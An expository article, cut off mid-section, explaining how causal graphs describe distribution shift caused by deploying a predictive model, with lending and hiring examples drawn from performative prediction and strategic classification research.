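# Causal graphs of the distribution shift that deploying a model causes

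## How a causal graph represents a model's deployment

Deployment-induced shift is a change in the data distribution caused by putting a predictive model into use. For example, the loan applications a bank receives may change after it begins scoring them with a model. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. It is an old problem in machine learning, but researchers have mostly attributed it to outside causes, such as an aging population, a recession or a hospital's new scanner. In deployment-induced shift, the model is itself one of the causes. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mean "directly affects". If the graph includes a node for the deployed model, researchers can work out in advance which variables the deployment can change and which statistical relations should still hold afterward.

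A lender has records of past borrowers, each with features X (income, debt, savings) and an outcome Y (whether the borrower repaid). It uses these records to train a model h, which turns features into a prediction Ŷ = h(X), and it lends to applicants whose predicted risk is low enough. The model did not exist when the past borrowers applied, but new applicants know about it, and some know roughly which features raise the score. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang et al., 2023) gives the example of an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings, facing a model that weights debt at −10 and savings at +5. Using savings to pay down debt raises the score, so the applicant applies with $20,000 of debt and no savings. If many applicants do the same, the lender's applicants will have a different distribution from the training data. The paper writes D(h)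 for this induced distribution, which depends on the h the lender deploys.

Some of the difference between old records and new applications would have appeared without the model's deployment. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that real shifts rarely come from the deployed model alone. It treats the data as a weighted blend of a response to the model (endogenous shift) and drift with other causes (exogenous shift). The weight is between 0 and 1 and can vary over time.

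### Performative prediction

The general study of predictions that alter what they predict goes by the name of performative prediction, after Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss on one fixed distribution. In performative prediction the quantity of interest is the loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about, the performative risk:

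$$PR(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(h)}\,[\,\ell(h; X, Y)\,]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The model appears twice, once as the model being tested and once as a cause of the test data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the lender can therefore reach a low risk in two ways. It can fit present conditions better, or it can steer people towards a distribution that is easier to predict.

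The distribution map is the function that takes each h to its D(h). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the framework posits no particular mechanism behind it. The framework therefore covers cases from strategic classification (people changing their features to obtain a favourable decision) to navigation apps whose recommended routes fill up with traffic. But D(h) is a single joint distribution over X and Y, and a lender who knows only that it changed does not know which part changed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank whose model has two effects. Customers with a high predicted risk get higher interest rates, which make default more likely, and customers also rearrange their finances to suit the model. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default conditional on the rate, but that would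 not address the rearranged finances. To choose a remedy, the bank needs to know which arrows leave h in the causal graph, and the distribution map does not show this.

### Nodes, arrows and the deployment node

Some nodes in a causal graph are observed, which means the model-builder has data on them. Unobserved nodes are missing from the data set but are included in the graph because they affect other nodes. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, losing a job reduces a borrower's savings and also leads to missed payments, so savings and repayment would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. If a lender approves people who have either a high income or a guarantor, approval is a collider. Among approved applicants, those with low incomes will tend to have guarantors, even if income and having a guarantor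 are unrelated in the whole population.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes deployment as an intervention on the causal diagram of a population. The lender sets the deployment node h, whose value is the model in use. In a graph without h, deployment looks like what *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) calls a soft intervention, in which a variable keeps its old causes but the function linking it to them changes.

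Thinking of h as something the lender sets also guards against wrongly attributing before-and-after differences in the data to the model. Suppose a recession prompts the lender to replace its model and also reduces everyone's savings. The recession then confounds h and X, so savings will differ between the old model's applicants and the new model's even if no applicant reacted to either model.

### Two reading rules

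The *downstream rule* is that replacing the model h can change the distributions of only the variables downstream of h. A variable is downstream if the arrows lead from h to it, directly or through other variables. A variable's distribution depends on its own mechanism and its ancestors in the graph, so if h is not an ancestor, replacing the model leaves that distribution unchanged.

The *separation rule* concerns relations between variables. P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome among people with given features, is guaranteed to stay fixed if X separates h from Y. "Separates" has an exact meaning here, d-separation, and it depends on paths. A path is any route along the arrows, ignoring which way they point. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, sets out when a path carries a dependence:

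- On a chain A → B → C, conditioning on B (comparing only cases with the same value of B) blocks the path.
- In a fork B ← A → C, conditioning on the common cause A blocks it.
- At a collider A → C ← B the path is closed to begin with, and conditioning on C, or on anything downstream of C, opens it.

If no open path connects two variables, they are d-separated, and therefore statistically independent given the variables conditioned on. Barboza and colleagues prove a version of this rule for data streams in which a single variable's mechanism changes.

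The separation rule guarantees that P(Y|X) stays the same when X separates h from Y, but it doesn't guarantee that P(Y|X) changes otherwise, because opposite effects may cancel. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020) distinguishes compatibility (separated variables are independent) from faithfulness (connected variables are dependent), and the rule needs only compatibility.

The guarantee also applies to the true conditional distribution, not to a fitted model. Barboza and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 records with a change every 2,000, and estimated P(Y|X) by fitting a logistic regression to successive windows of data. Their estimate moved even when they changed only the variables at the top of the graph and left every mechanism intact, probably because a simple classifier fits a curved boundary differently when the data lie in a different region. Accuracy fell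 noticeably in one of their three graphs and mostly held in the other two.

### Covariate, target and concept shift

Three small graphs give the standard kinds of shift.

| Graph | What can move | What stays fixed | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| h → X → Y | X, and Y through it | Y given X | covariate shift |
| h → Y → X | Y, and X through it | X given Y | target shift |
| h → Y ← X | Y, and Y given X | X | concept shift |

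In h → X → Y, applicants change their features, and the features affect repayment. The only path from h to Y is a chain through X, so conditioning on X blocks it. More applicants may have low debt than before, but applicants with a given level of debt and savings are as likely to repay as before. The overall repayment rate can still change, because h affects Y through X.

In the graph h → Y → X, the features are signs of the outcome, not causes of it. Suppose that half of all applicants will repay, and that 80 per cent of those who will repay have a clean payment record, compared with 30 per cent of those who will default. An applicant with a clean record then has a 73 per cent chance of repaying. If the deployment attracts more reliable applicants, so that 70 per cent of them will repay, that chance rises to 86 per cent. P(Y|X) has changed even though P(X|Y), the share of each group with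 a clean record, has stayed the same. A lender that kept its old model would now underestimate how likely applicants with clean records are to repay.

In the graph with h → Y alongside X → Y, nobody's features change. The interest-rate effect has this form. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues draw it with the prediction as an intermediate step, so that h acts on Y through Ŷ, and the relation the lender wants to learn becomes

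$$P(Y\mid X) = \int P(Y\mid \hat Y, X)\,P(\hat Y\mid X)\,d\hat Y$$

The second factor under the integral is the deployed model. Replacing the model changes the left-hand side, even though borrowers respond to any given interest rate as they did before. In the paper's linear example, the outcome contains a term α times the prediction. A lender that trains on data gathered under one model and then deploys another incurs an extra loss that grows with α and with the distance between the two models' predictions. For squared error, the extra loss is α² times the mean squared difference between those predictions.

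The link between causal direction and kinds of shift goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which covers the simplest case of one cause and one effect with no unobserved confounders. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) argues that when X causes Y, the mechanism is independent of its input, so a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), and the result is covariate shift. This is a reasonable default when the shift comes from outside. It is weaker when deployment causes the shift, because a single model h can act on both the input and the mechanism, as in the example of the bank with two effects. A lender who leaves the arrow h → Y out of the graph therefore has to justify the omission.

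### What the arrows assume

Leaving out an arrow requires a strong argument. By the convention that Suzuki and colleagues describe, an arrow belongs in the graph if the direct effect exists for at least one individual in the population, or if one is unwilling to assume that it exists for nobody. Omitting h → Y therefore means assuming that the model changes no applicant's repayment except through the recorded features, which is hard to believe when a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk. Drawing the arrow assumes much less, because it doesn't specify how large the effect is or how many people it reaches.

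If the arrow does belong there, recording more variables may restore the separation. When h reaches Y only through X and the interest rate, conditioning on both blocks every path, so the chance of repayment given features and rate is the same under any model. This is the bank's partial remedy in graph terms. That chance can still be hard to estimate. If the rate is a fixed function of X, each kind of applicant appears in the data at only one rate, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of the prediction is then not recoverable in general. They find that it becomes recoverable under extra conditions, for instance when the lender adds some randomness to its predictions.

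Conditioning on a variable can also make predictions less stable. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives a medical example. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Prescribing policy differs between hospitals but does not affect who has cancer. Aspirin is a collider, with arrows from policy and from smoking, so a diagnostic model that uses aspirin as a feature opens the path policy → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. A prescription is then evidence of smoking, and hence of cancer, in hospitals that give aspirin mainly to smokers, but not in hospitals that give it to everyone. Using chest pain instead does not help, because aspirin affects chest pain, so no recorded feature in this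 graph supports a stable prediction by ordinary conditioning. An entry in a loan file can cause the same problem if applicants can game it and something unrecorded affects both the entry and repayment.

Subbaswamy and colleagues draw the prescribing policy as a square to distinguish it from ordinary variables. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses squares for what it calls shift variables. A shift variable is an index of environments, such as hospitals or the years before and after COVID-19. It has no probability distribution over its values, and it has an arrow to each variable whose distribution can differ between environments. In this notation, the deployment node is a square whose values are the models a lender might deploy.

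Butler and colleagues use causal graphs because the statistical names for shifts are ambiguous. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The right correction was to calibrate the measurements, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment that produces different readings for the same patient. Butler and colleagues also show that even a genuine covariate shift can come from several different graphs.

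### Where deployment can act

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five types of feedback loop by which component of the system the decision causally affects. Each type corresponds to an arrow that runs from h, through the decision, to that component. All five types can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision affects | Example in lending |
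|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who enters the pool | people from a group with many rejections stop applying |
| Individual | the person's actual attributes | a loan changes the borrower's creditworthiness |
| Feature | the recorded attributes, X | repaying a loan raises the credit score, defaulting lowers it |
| Model | the data that train the next model | the lender sees repayment only for people who received loans |
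| Outcome | Y, before anyone observes it | a higher interest rate makes default likelier |

The standard causal graph is acyclic, so no variable can be its own ancestor. A loop therefore has to be drawn over time, with separate nodes for this year's model and next year's. The model loop becomes a chain from this year's h through the lending decisions and the resulting records to next year's h. This loop changes what the lender sees but does not by itself change the borrowers. The individual loop is awkward for a different reason. Creditworthiness is usually unobserved and affects both the credit score and repayment, so a change in it affects X and Y along separate paths, and neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is guaranteed to stay the same.

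*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, adopts the same list. Both classifications add adversarial loops, in which people react to the decision rule to do better under it. Fybish and Susnjak equate these with strategic classification. An adversarial loop can run through the recorded features, as when an applicant opens several credit lines to look better on paper, or through the person's actual attributes, as when a student prepares for a college's published admission rule and becomes better qualified. Pagan and colleagues found the two hard to tell apart in the literature, because many papers are written as if the decision changes people's qualifications when their authors often mean that it changes only the recorded features.

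## Loan applicants: two graphs for one lender

An applicant who spends all $20,000 of their savings on paying down debt is no richer afterwards, because their debts still exceed their savings by $20,000. Their score rises because the model gives debt more weight than savings. It is less clear whether they have become more likely to repay. Lower monthly payments on the old debt should help, but the applicant has no savings left to cover a month without wages.

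Chen and colleagues, who gave this example, draw two causal graphs for responses to a deployed model. The *covariate-shift graph* expands h → X → Y, and the *target-shift graph* expands h → Y → X. For each, they ask how much accuracy a lender loses by training on old records as if nobody would respond to the model.

Their measure is the induced risk, which is the performative risk with a loss of 1 for every mistake and 0 otherwise. It is the share of people a model gets wrong once it is in use:

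$$\mathrm{Err}_{D(h)}(h) = P_{D(h)}\big(h(X)\neq Y\big)$$

An outcome is +1 if the applicant repays and −1 if the applicant defaults, and a prediction is +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. Let hₛ be the model with the lowest error on the source data (the old records), and let hₜ be the model with the lowest induced risk. A lender that ignores the response deploys hₛ. Its avoidable loss is the induced risk of hₛ minus that of hₜ.

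### Features change, and repayment follows

Chen and colleagues draw every variable twice, once as it stands in the old records and once, with a prime, as it stands after deployment. Grey nodes are variables the lender can observe. Transparent nodes are variables it cannot observe while training, because the deployment has not happened yet. A red arrow marks the effect of the model. The equations behind their simulations show how the nodes connect in the covariate-shift graph:

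$$X_1\sim \mathrm{Unif}(-1,1),\qquad X_2=1.2X_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad X_3=-X_1^2+\varepsilon_3,\qquad Y=\mathrm{sign}(X_2)$$

Here ε₂ and ε₃ are normally distributed noise. X₁ has no causes in the graph. It affects X₂ and X₃, and the sign of X₂ alone determines Y. The prediction h(X) uses all three features. After deployment, an arrow runs from h(X) to X₁′. The change then passes along the old arrows to X₂′ and X₃′, and from X₂′ to Y′. Every path from the model to Y′ goes through the features, so by the separation rule P(Y|X) stays the same.

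The response in these simulations is an odd one:

$$X_1' = X_1 + c\,(h(X)-1),\qquad c>0$$

An approved applicant has h(X) = +1, and their features don't change. A rejected applicant has h(X) = −1, so X₁ falls by 2c, which lowers X₂ and makes default more likely. The applicant with the savings moved towards approval instead, so the equation describes something closer to discouragement after a refusal. It also lets the lender cause the defaults it predicts. If c is large enough, rejecting everyone turns nearly everyone into a defaulter, and the lender's error drops almost to zero.

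### Features change, and repayment does not

In the original model of strategic classification, nobody's outcome changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used that number to select students, parents could fill the attic with unread books without making their children any better prepared.

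The paper turns this into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the lender and publishes a classifier h. Contestant stands for all the applicants, sees h, and moves each of them from their original features x to new features Δ(x) at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). With y(x) for the true label that belongs to the original features, the payoffs are:

$$\text{Jury: } P\big(h(\Delta(x)) = y(x)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}\big[h(\Delta(x)) - c(x,\Delta(x))\big]$$

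An applicant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1. A rejected applicant's best response is therefore to adopt the lowest-cost features that h accepts, if they cost less than 2. Accepted applicants keep their features. Jury knows this and moves first, which makes the game a Stackelberg competition, in which a leader commits to a strategy before a follower responds.

The causal graph of the game is h → X′ ← X → Y. The outcome Y is not downstream of h, so the overall repayment rate stays the same. But the lender sees only X′, which is a collider. Conditioning on it opens the path from h to Y, and P(Y|X′) changes. A low-debt application is weaker evidence of repayment than it used to be, because some people who now submit one had high debt a month earlier. P(X′|Y) changes too, so this is neither covariate shift nor target shift.

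The difference between the two views affects what the lender should do. Suppose applicants have a single feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, those at 0.6 or above repay, and a rejected applicant will raise it by up to 0.3 to win approval.

| Threshold | If movers are gaming | If repayment follows the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | the lender wrongly approves the 30 per cent who start between 0.3 and 0.6 | the same 30 per cent become good borrowers, and the lender makes no mistakes |
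| 0.9 | the lender approves exactly the 40 per cent who would have repaid anyway | the lender makes no mistakes, but nobody below 0.6 improves |

A lender that believes its applicants are gaming should raise the bar to 0.9. If it is wrong about that, its accuracy remains perfect and it never finds out that 30 per cent of the pool could have become good borrowers. Even when it is right, the applicants between 0.6 and 0.9 must pay to reach a bar that exists to keep others out. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) makes this objection in general. Jury's best strategy puts a high burden on the people it classifies, and for a broad class of costs any other Nash equilibrium of the game burdens them less. (In a Nash equilibrium neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and Jury has no commitment to exploit.)

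Jury's best classifier is easy to find if costs are *separable*, meaning they have the form c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)). In the simplest case, each state has a value g, and moving to a higher value costs the difference. Jury then ranks applicants by g, uses labelled examples to choose the best cutoff, and publishes a cutoff two units higher, because applicants up to two units below the published cutoff will move up to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that this method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible payoff with a polynomial amount of data and computing time. The costs alone determine the ranking, so the repayment data affect only the choice of cutoff.

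Separability is a strong condition because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out. That is reasonable for income, which is hard to raise and easy to lower, but less so for occupation, where switching costs something either way. Hardt and colleagues show that without separability, no efficient algorithm gets close to the optimum for general costs unless P = NP, even when Jury knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a local optimum is PLS-hard, which puts it among local-search problems that researchers believe have no generally fast algorithm.

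Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. They used 15 features and set the cost of changing each one by hand. Removing a link had a high cost, because a spam message without its link earns nothing, and adding words had a low cost. They also made the spammers' actual costs differ from those assumed in building the classifier. Their method beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, even with a small amount of gaming. However, the researchers did not observe spammers reacting to the classifier. They calculated the best responses from a cost function whose values they call "rather arbitrary", so the result shows robustness to errors in the costs but is little evidence of how spammers behave.

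### How much accuracy the lender can lose

Chen and colleagues depart from this model by assuming that an applicant who changes features also takes on the repayment chances that go with the new ones. That lets the lender describe the future with old data. The importance weight of a feature value is its frequency after deployment divided by its frequency before:

$$\omega_x(h)=\frac{P_{D(h)}(X=x)}{P_{S}(X=x)}$$

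If applicants with low debt and no savings go from 2 to 6 per cent of the pool, their weight is 3. Since P(Y|X) is fixed, the induced risk is the weighted share of mistakes on the old records. The weights average 1, so it can also be written as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{D(h)}(h)=\mathrm{Err}_{S}(h)+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\omega_X(h),\,\mathbb{1}[h(X)\neq Y]\big)$$

A model gets worse after deployment if people move towards feature values where it often errs, and better if they move away. The formula requires that every combination of debt and savings among new applicants also occurred among past applicants, because a combination that no past applicant had would have an infinite weight.

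The upper bound on the avoidable loss comes from applying this identity to both models. On the old records hₛ is at least as accurate as hₜ, so only the covariances can put hₜ ahead. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_{D(h_s)}(h_s)-\mathrm{Err}_{D(h_t)}(h_t)\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_S(h_t)}\,\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,\omega_X(h_s)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,\omega_X(h_t)}\Big)$$

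The loss is small if few people move in response to either model, or if hₜ makes few mistakes on the old records.

Chen and colleagues return to the example of one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a lender that approves everyone at or above a threshold. The cost of a move is its length, and no applicant can spend more than a budget B. Approval is worth 2 and no move within the interval costs more than 1, so the budget sets the limit on movement. An applicant at distance d below the threshold succeeds in moving with probability 1 − d/B. In the version the proof uses, a successful applicant lands at random between the threshold and the furthest point within their budget. With a threshold of 0.6 and B = 0.3, almost nobody remains just below 0.6, and the density just above it doubles. The change in density shrinks to zero at 0.3 and 0.9, and 15 per cent of all applicants cross the threshold.

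The variance of the weights in this set-up is 2B/3, wherever the threshold is, as long as the affected range fits inside the interval. Chen and colleagues conclude that the avoidable loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2B}{3}\,\mathrm{Err}_S(h_t)}$$

With B = 0.3 and an error of 0.1 for hₜ on the old records, this is √0.02, or about 0.14. The figure should be twice as large, because the general bound adds two standard deviations, one for each model, and both equal √(2B/3) here. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the lender loses no more than 28 percentage points of accuracy.

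Both figures are probably far above what a lender would lose. Suppose that an applicant's chance of repaying equals the value of the feature. On the old records, the best threshold is 0.5, with an error of 25 per cent. If B is 0.3, keeping this threshold also gives an induced risk of 25 per cent. Once applicants respond, the best threshold is 0.65, with an induced risk of 22.75 per cent. The avoidable loss is therefore 2.25 points, compared with the theorem's limit of about 47 for this case. The higher threshold does better because the people who cross it land where repayment is more likely and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this effect as steering.

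To work out the threshold bound, a lender needs a model of how applicants respond. The bound contains the error of hₜ on the old records, and hₜ is the best model given how D(h) depends on h. The budget and success probabilities above already are such a response model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the lender can work out the bound without knowing how D(h) depends on h, since the bound contains only an error on the old records. Elsewhere in the paper, they more carefully advise the lender to posit a response model, or to list several candidates and take the worst case.

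### A floor under the error

A second kind of bound runs in the other direction and gives an error that no model can avoid. Suppose that after deployment the share of applicants who repay goes from 50 to 60 per cent, while the share the model approves goes from 50 to 52. The model must be wrong about at least 8 per cent of people in the second period, because it approves too few. In general, a mismatch between the two shifts has to appear as errors before deployment, after it, or both:

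$$\max\{\mathrm{Err}_S(h),\mathrm{Err}_{D(h)}(h)\}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(|\text{change in repayment rate}|-|\text{change in approval rate}|\Big)$$

For the numbers above, the formula guarantees an error of at least 4 per cent in one of the two periods.

The right-hand side can be negative, which makes the bound uninformative. Chen and colleagues list three conditions under which the right-hand side is positive in the covariate-shift graph. One is that the feature values that become more common tend to be those where the chance of repaying exceeds the model's prediction (1 for approval, 0 for rejection). Their threshold example fails this condition. In that example, everyone who moves goes from rejection to approval, which adds one approval and at most one repayment. Approvals therefore rise at least as much as repayments, and the bound is never above zero.

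The simulation's discouraged applicants, by contrast, were already below the approval threshold and drop further, so repayments fall while approvals should stay about the same. This response gives a positive floor, but it isn't the behaviour strategic classification is about.

Chen and colleagues also derive a looser version, in which the change in the whole feature distribution replaces the change in the approval rate:

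$$\max\{\mathrm{Err}_S(h),\mathrm{Err}_{D(h)}(h)\}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{TV}\big(P_S(Y),P_{D(h)}(Y)\big)-d_{TV}\big(P_S(X),P_{D(h)}(X)\big)\Big)$$

The total variation distance, written d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The induced distribution D(h) appears in both terms of the bound, which contradicts the paper's remark that the bound contains no function of that distribution, so a lender can compute it before deploying anything. Chen and colleagues' description of the bound as "model-independent" in their 2022 preprint is wrong for the same reason. The looser bound is also useless in the covariate-shift graph. A fixed P(Y|X) turns features into outcomes in that graph, so the distribution of outcomes can never move further than the distribution of features.

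### Repayment changes, and the features follow

The target-shift graph has nearly the same nodes, but the arrows are rearranged so that Y comes first. In the simulation, a coin toss with probability α sets Y, which is whether someone is a good borrower. X₁ follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose centre depends on Y. X₂ is −0.8 times X₁ plus noise, and X₃ is 0.2 times Y plus noise.

| | Covariate-shift graph | Target-shift graph |
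|---|---|---|
| Direct causes of X₁ | none | Y |
| Direct causes of X₂ | X₁ | X₁ |
| Direct causes of X₃ | X₁ | Y |
| Direct causes of Y | X₂ | none |
| What the model changes directly | X₁′ | Y′ |
| What changes downstream | X₂′, X₃′, Y′ | X₁′, X₂′, X₃′ |
| What stays fixed | P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) |

The response consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and original outcome. One is the chance that an applicant who would have defaulted becomes a good borrower after the lender approves them. The simulation then generates new features from the new Y in the same way as before.

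To derive such probabilities from behaviour, Chen and colleagues borrow replicator dynamics from evolutionary game theory. In that theory people copy whatever works for others, so a strategy spreads if it does better than average. The strategies here are being a good borrower and being a bad one. If p is the share of good borrowers before deployment and p(h) the share after it,

$$\frac{p(h)}{p}=\frac{\text{fitness of good borrowers}}{\text{average fitness}}$$

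The paper sets each group's fitness equal to the model's accuracy on that group. Suppose half of all applicants are good borrowers, and the model approves 90 per cent of the good ones and rejects 70 per cent of the bad ones. Average fitness is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. The new share of good borrowers is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.5625.

This choice of fitness makes little sense for loans. It counts a bad borrower as successful when the lender turns them down, so the more reliably a lender rejects defaulters, the more attractive defaulting becomes. Applicants want the money. If fitness is instead the chance of approval, good borrowers score 0.9 and bad ones 0.3, and the share of good borrowers rises to 0.75. An appendix to the paper allows other definitions of fitness, with a separate reward for each combination of outcome and decision. The paper uses gradient descent with that version to train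 a threshold directly for low induced risk, and this threshold beat hₛ in every setting of its toy simulations.

In the target-shift graph the floor under the error takes a simpler form. TPR is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, and FPR the share of bad ones:

$$\max\{\mathrm{Err}_S(h),\mathrm{Err}_{D(h)}(h)\}\;\ge\;\frac{|p-p(h)|\,\big(1-|TPR-FPR|\big)}{2}$$

In the example, the bound is 0.0625 × (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent. This is correct, but a lender would learn little from it, because the actual errors are 20 per cent before deployment and 18.75 per cent after. The error falls because the response increases the share of people for whom this model is accurate.

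The upper bound for this graph has one term for how differently hₛ and hₜ change the share of good borrowers, and another for how differently the two models treat people of each kind. Chen and colleagues claim that under replicator dynamics the lender can bound the first term from old data alone, but the bound they give cannot be right. It is proportional to the difference between the two models' errors on the old records, so it is zero whenever those errors are equal, even if the models change the share of good borrowers differently. For example, a second model that approves 70 per cent of good borrowers and rejects 90 per cent of bad ones is wrong about 20 per cent of the old applicants, the same as the first model. But it reduces the share of good borrowers to 0.4375, while the first raises it to 0.5625. The formula has different denominators in the published paper and the preprint, but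 both versions have this problem.

Later work explains the behaviour behind the target-shift graph better than imitation does. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) considers an employer who gives job applicants a noisy skill test. Workers can pay for training to become skilled, and their skill affects their score. Training benefits workers more when the employer is much likelier to hire skilled people than unskilled ones, so a test that separates the two badly gives workers little reason to train. The idea comes from Coate and Loury's (1993) model of the labour market. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) generalises this setup by letting people change both their features and their outcome, but only through an action such as training. The deployed model then affects D(h) only by changing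 how many people take each action.

### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. For the simulated data, they generated old records from the equations of each graph, fitted a logistic regression, and varied its approval threshold to find hₛ. They then applied the response equations and searched for hₜ among the same thresholds. The induced risk of hₛ was higher than that of hₜ in all four data sets. This is weak evidence of a problem, since by definition hₜ can't have the higher induced risk. The sizes are more informative. The upper bounds were of the same order as the actual loss under target shift but relatively loose under covariate shift. The lower bounds were about the right size except in one of the target-shift data sets.

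The covariate-shift simulation is also an easy test, because X₂ alone determines the outcome. A model that used only X₂ would predict every applicant's outcome correctly, before and after deployment, so any avoidable loss comes from an imperfect fit to the old records.

The other experiment starts from real credit scores. The FICO data set has more than 300,000 TransUnion scores for Black, Asian, Hispanic and white clients. Chen and colleagues used the distribution of scores in each group to create an artificial population with equal numbers from all four. Each person's score is their chance of repaying, between 0 and 1, and the lender cannot see it. The lender sees three features instead. One is 1.5 times the score plus a little noise, and the other two are noisy versions of group membership. At every step the lender fits the most accurate threshold to the current population. The lender's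 decision then changes a person's score by 1 per cent of its value, the repayment outcome changes it by half a per cent, and the process repeats with the new scores.

The upper bound held over the steps they plotted, the lower bound was positive, and hₛ again did worse than hₜ. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large model weights during training, did not noticeably reduce the avoidable loss at any strength they tried.

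Only the starting scores in this experiment are real. The 1 per cent and the half per cent are assumptions, and no real borrower responded to a decision. The simulation also doesn't match either graph, because a hidden score affects both the features and repayment, as it does in the later case of repeated credit decisions. P(Y|X) therefore changes a little whenever the distribution of scores does. The covariate-shift bounds apply only approximately, but the discrepancy is probably minor because the first feature has little noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the responses were synthetic and name data from real people as a next step.

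### Which graph fits a lender

Applicants can respond to a model only if they know something about it, and in lending they often do. Chen and colleagues note that credit-score companies publish their criteria, and that outsiders can work out a model's parameters by sending it queries. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a poor defence against gaming, because information leaks and people can learn the rule from its decisions.

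The covariate-shift graph also assumes that applicants who move to a new feature value repay as often as those who already had it. The applicant with $20,000 of debt and no savings left is therefore compared with past applicants who had the same debt and no savings. If debt affects repayment through the monthly bill, they should repay at similar rates. If past applicants had low debt because they were careful with money or had secure jobs, the new applicant may not resemble them, and P(Y|X) may not stay fixed (a later case covers such hidden causes). An applicant who borrows $10,000 from a relative for the week of the application has changed only a recorded feature, and belongs in Hardt and colleagues' graph. The same loan file can contain both kinds of change.

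Applicants can also respond by not applying in future, as Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) mention in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. The paper applies the same two shift assumptions separately within each demographic group. P(Y|X) stays the same if people drop out because of what is in their file, but changes if they drop out because they expect to lose their job and the file doesn't show it.

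The target-shift graph suits features that are symptoms of reliability, such as a record of paying bills on time. It rules out the savings-for-debt applicant, because in this graph nobody can change a feature directly. Applicants also submit their features before they repay or default, so repayment of this loan can't have caused those features. Y therefore has to mean a lasting quality of the borrower that shows first in the features and later in repayment.

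The graph also assumes that features are generated afresh from the new Y, but real payment records persist. Someone the lender approved because of an unusually clean record will still have most of that record next year, even if their reliability has changed. If the graph includes arrows from the old features to the new ones, P(X|Y) can differ from one model to another, because each model selects applicants on features that persist.

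A lender can test the covariate-shift assumption with its own loan records by comparing borrowers who recently paid down debt with borrowers who had low debt for years, at equal values of every recorded feature. If the two groups repay equally often, the assumption holds for debt. If the borrowers who recently paid down debt default as often as their old debt would have predicted, they were gaming the model. The lender sees repayment only for applicants it approved, but this does not bias the comparison when approval depends only on the recorded features. The missing data does distort P(X|Y), because the rejected applicants have low scores, so the lender would have to approve some applicants its model rejects to check the target-shift assumption.

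## Job applicants: whether changing a feature changes the outcome

Employers face a doubt similar to the lender's about applicants who pay down debt. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) describes a software company that screens applicants with a model that favours people who have contributed to open-source projects. Some applicants realise this and contribute more. Whether they also become better engineers depends on why past applicants who contributed more were also more skilled. Contributing may teach people to program, which gives the graph X → Y, where X is contributions and Y is skill. Or skilled people may just be more likely to contribute, which gives Y → X.

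### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose contributions and skill each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Either of these equations could have produced the data:

$$X\to Y:\;\; Y=0.6X+U_Y\qquad\qquad Y\to X:\;\; X=0.6Y+U_X$$

In both, the noise U has variance 0.64 and is independent of the cause. The two equations give the same joint distribution, so the company's records fit both graphs equally well, however many past applicants they cover.

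The graphs disagree once the company deploys its model. Suppose every applicant responds by adding one unit of contributions.

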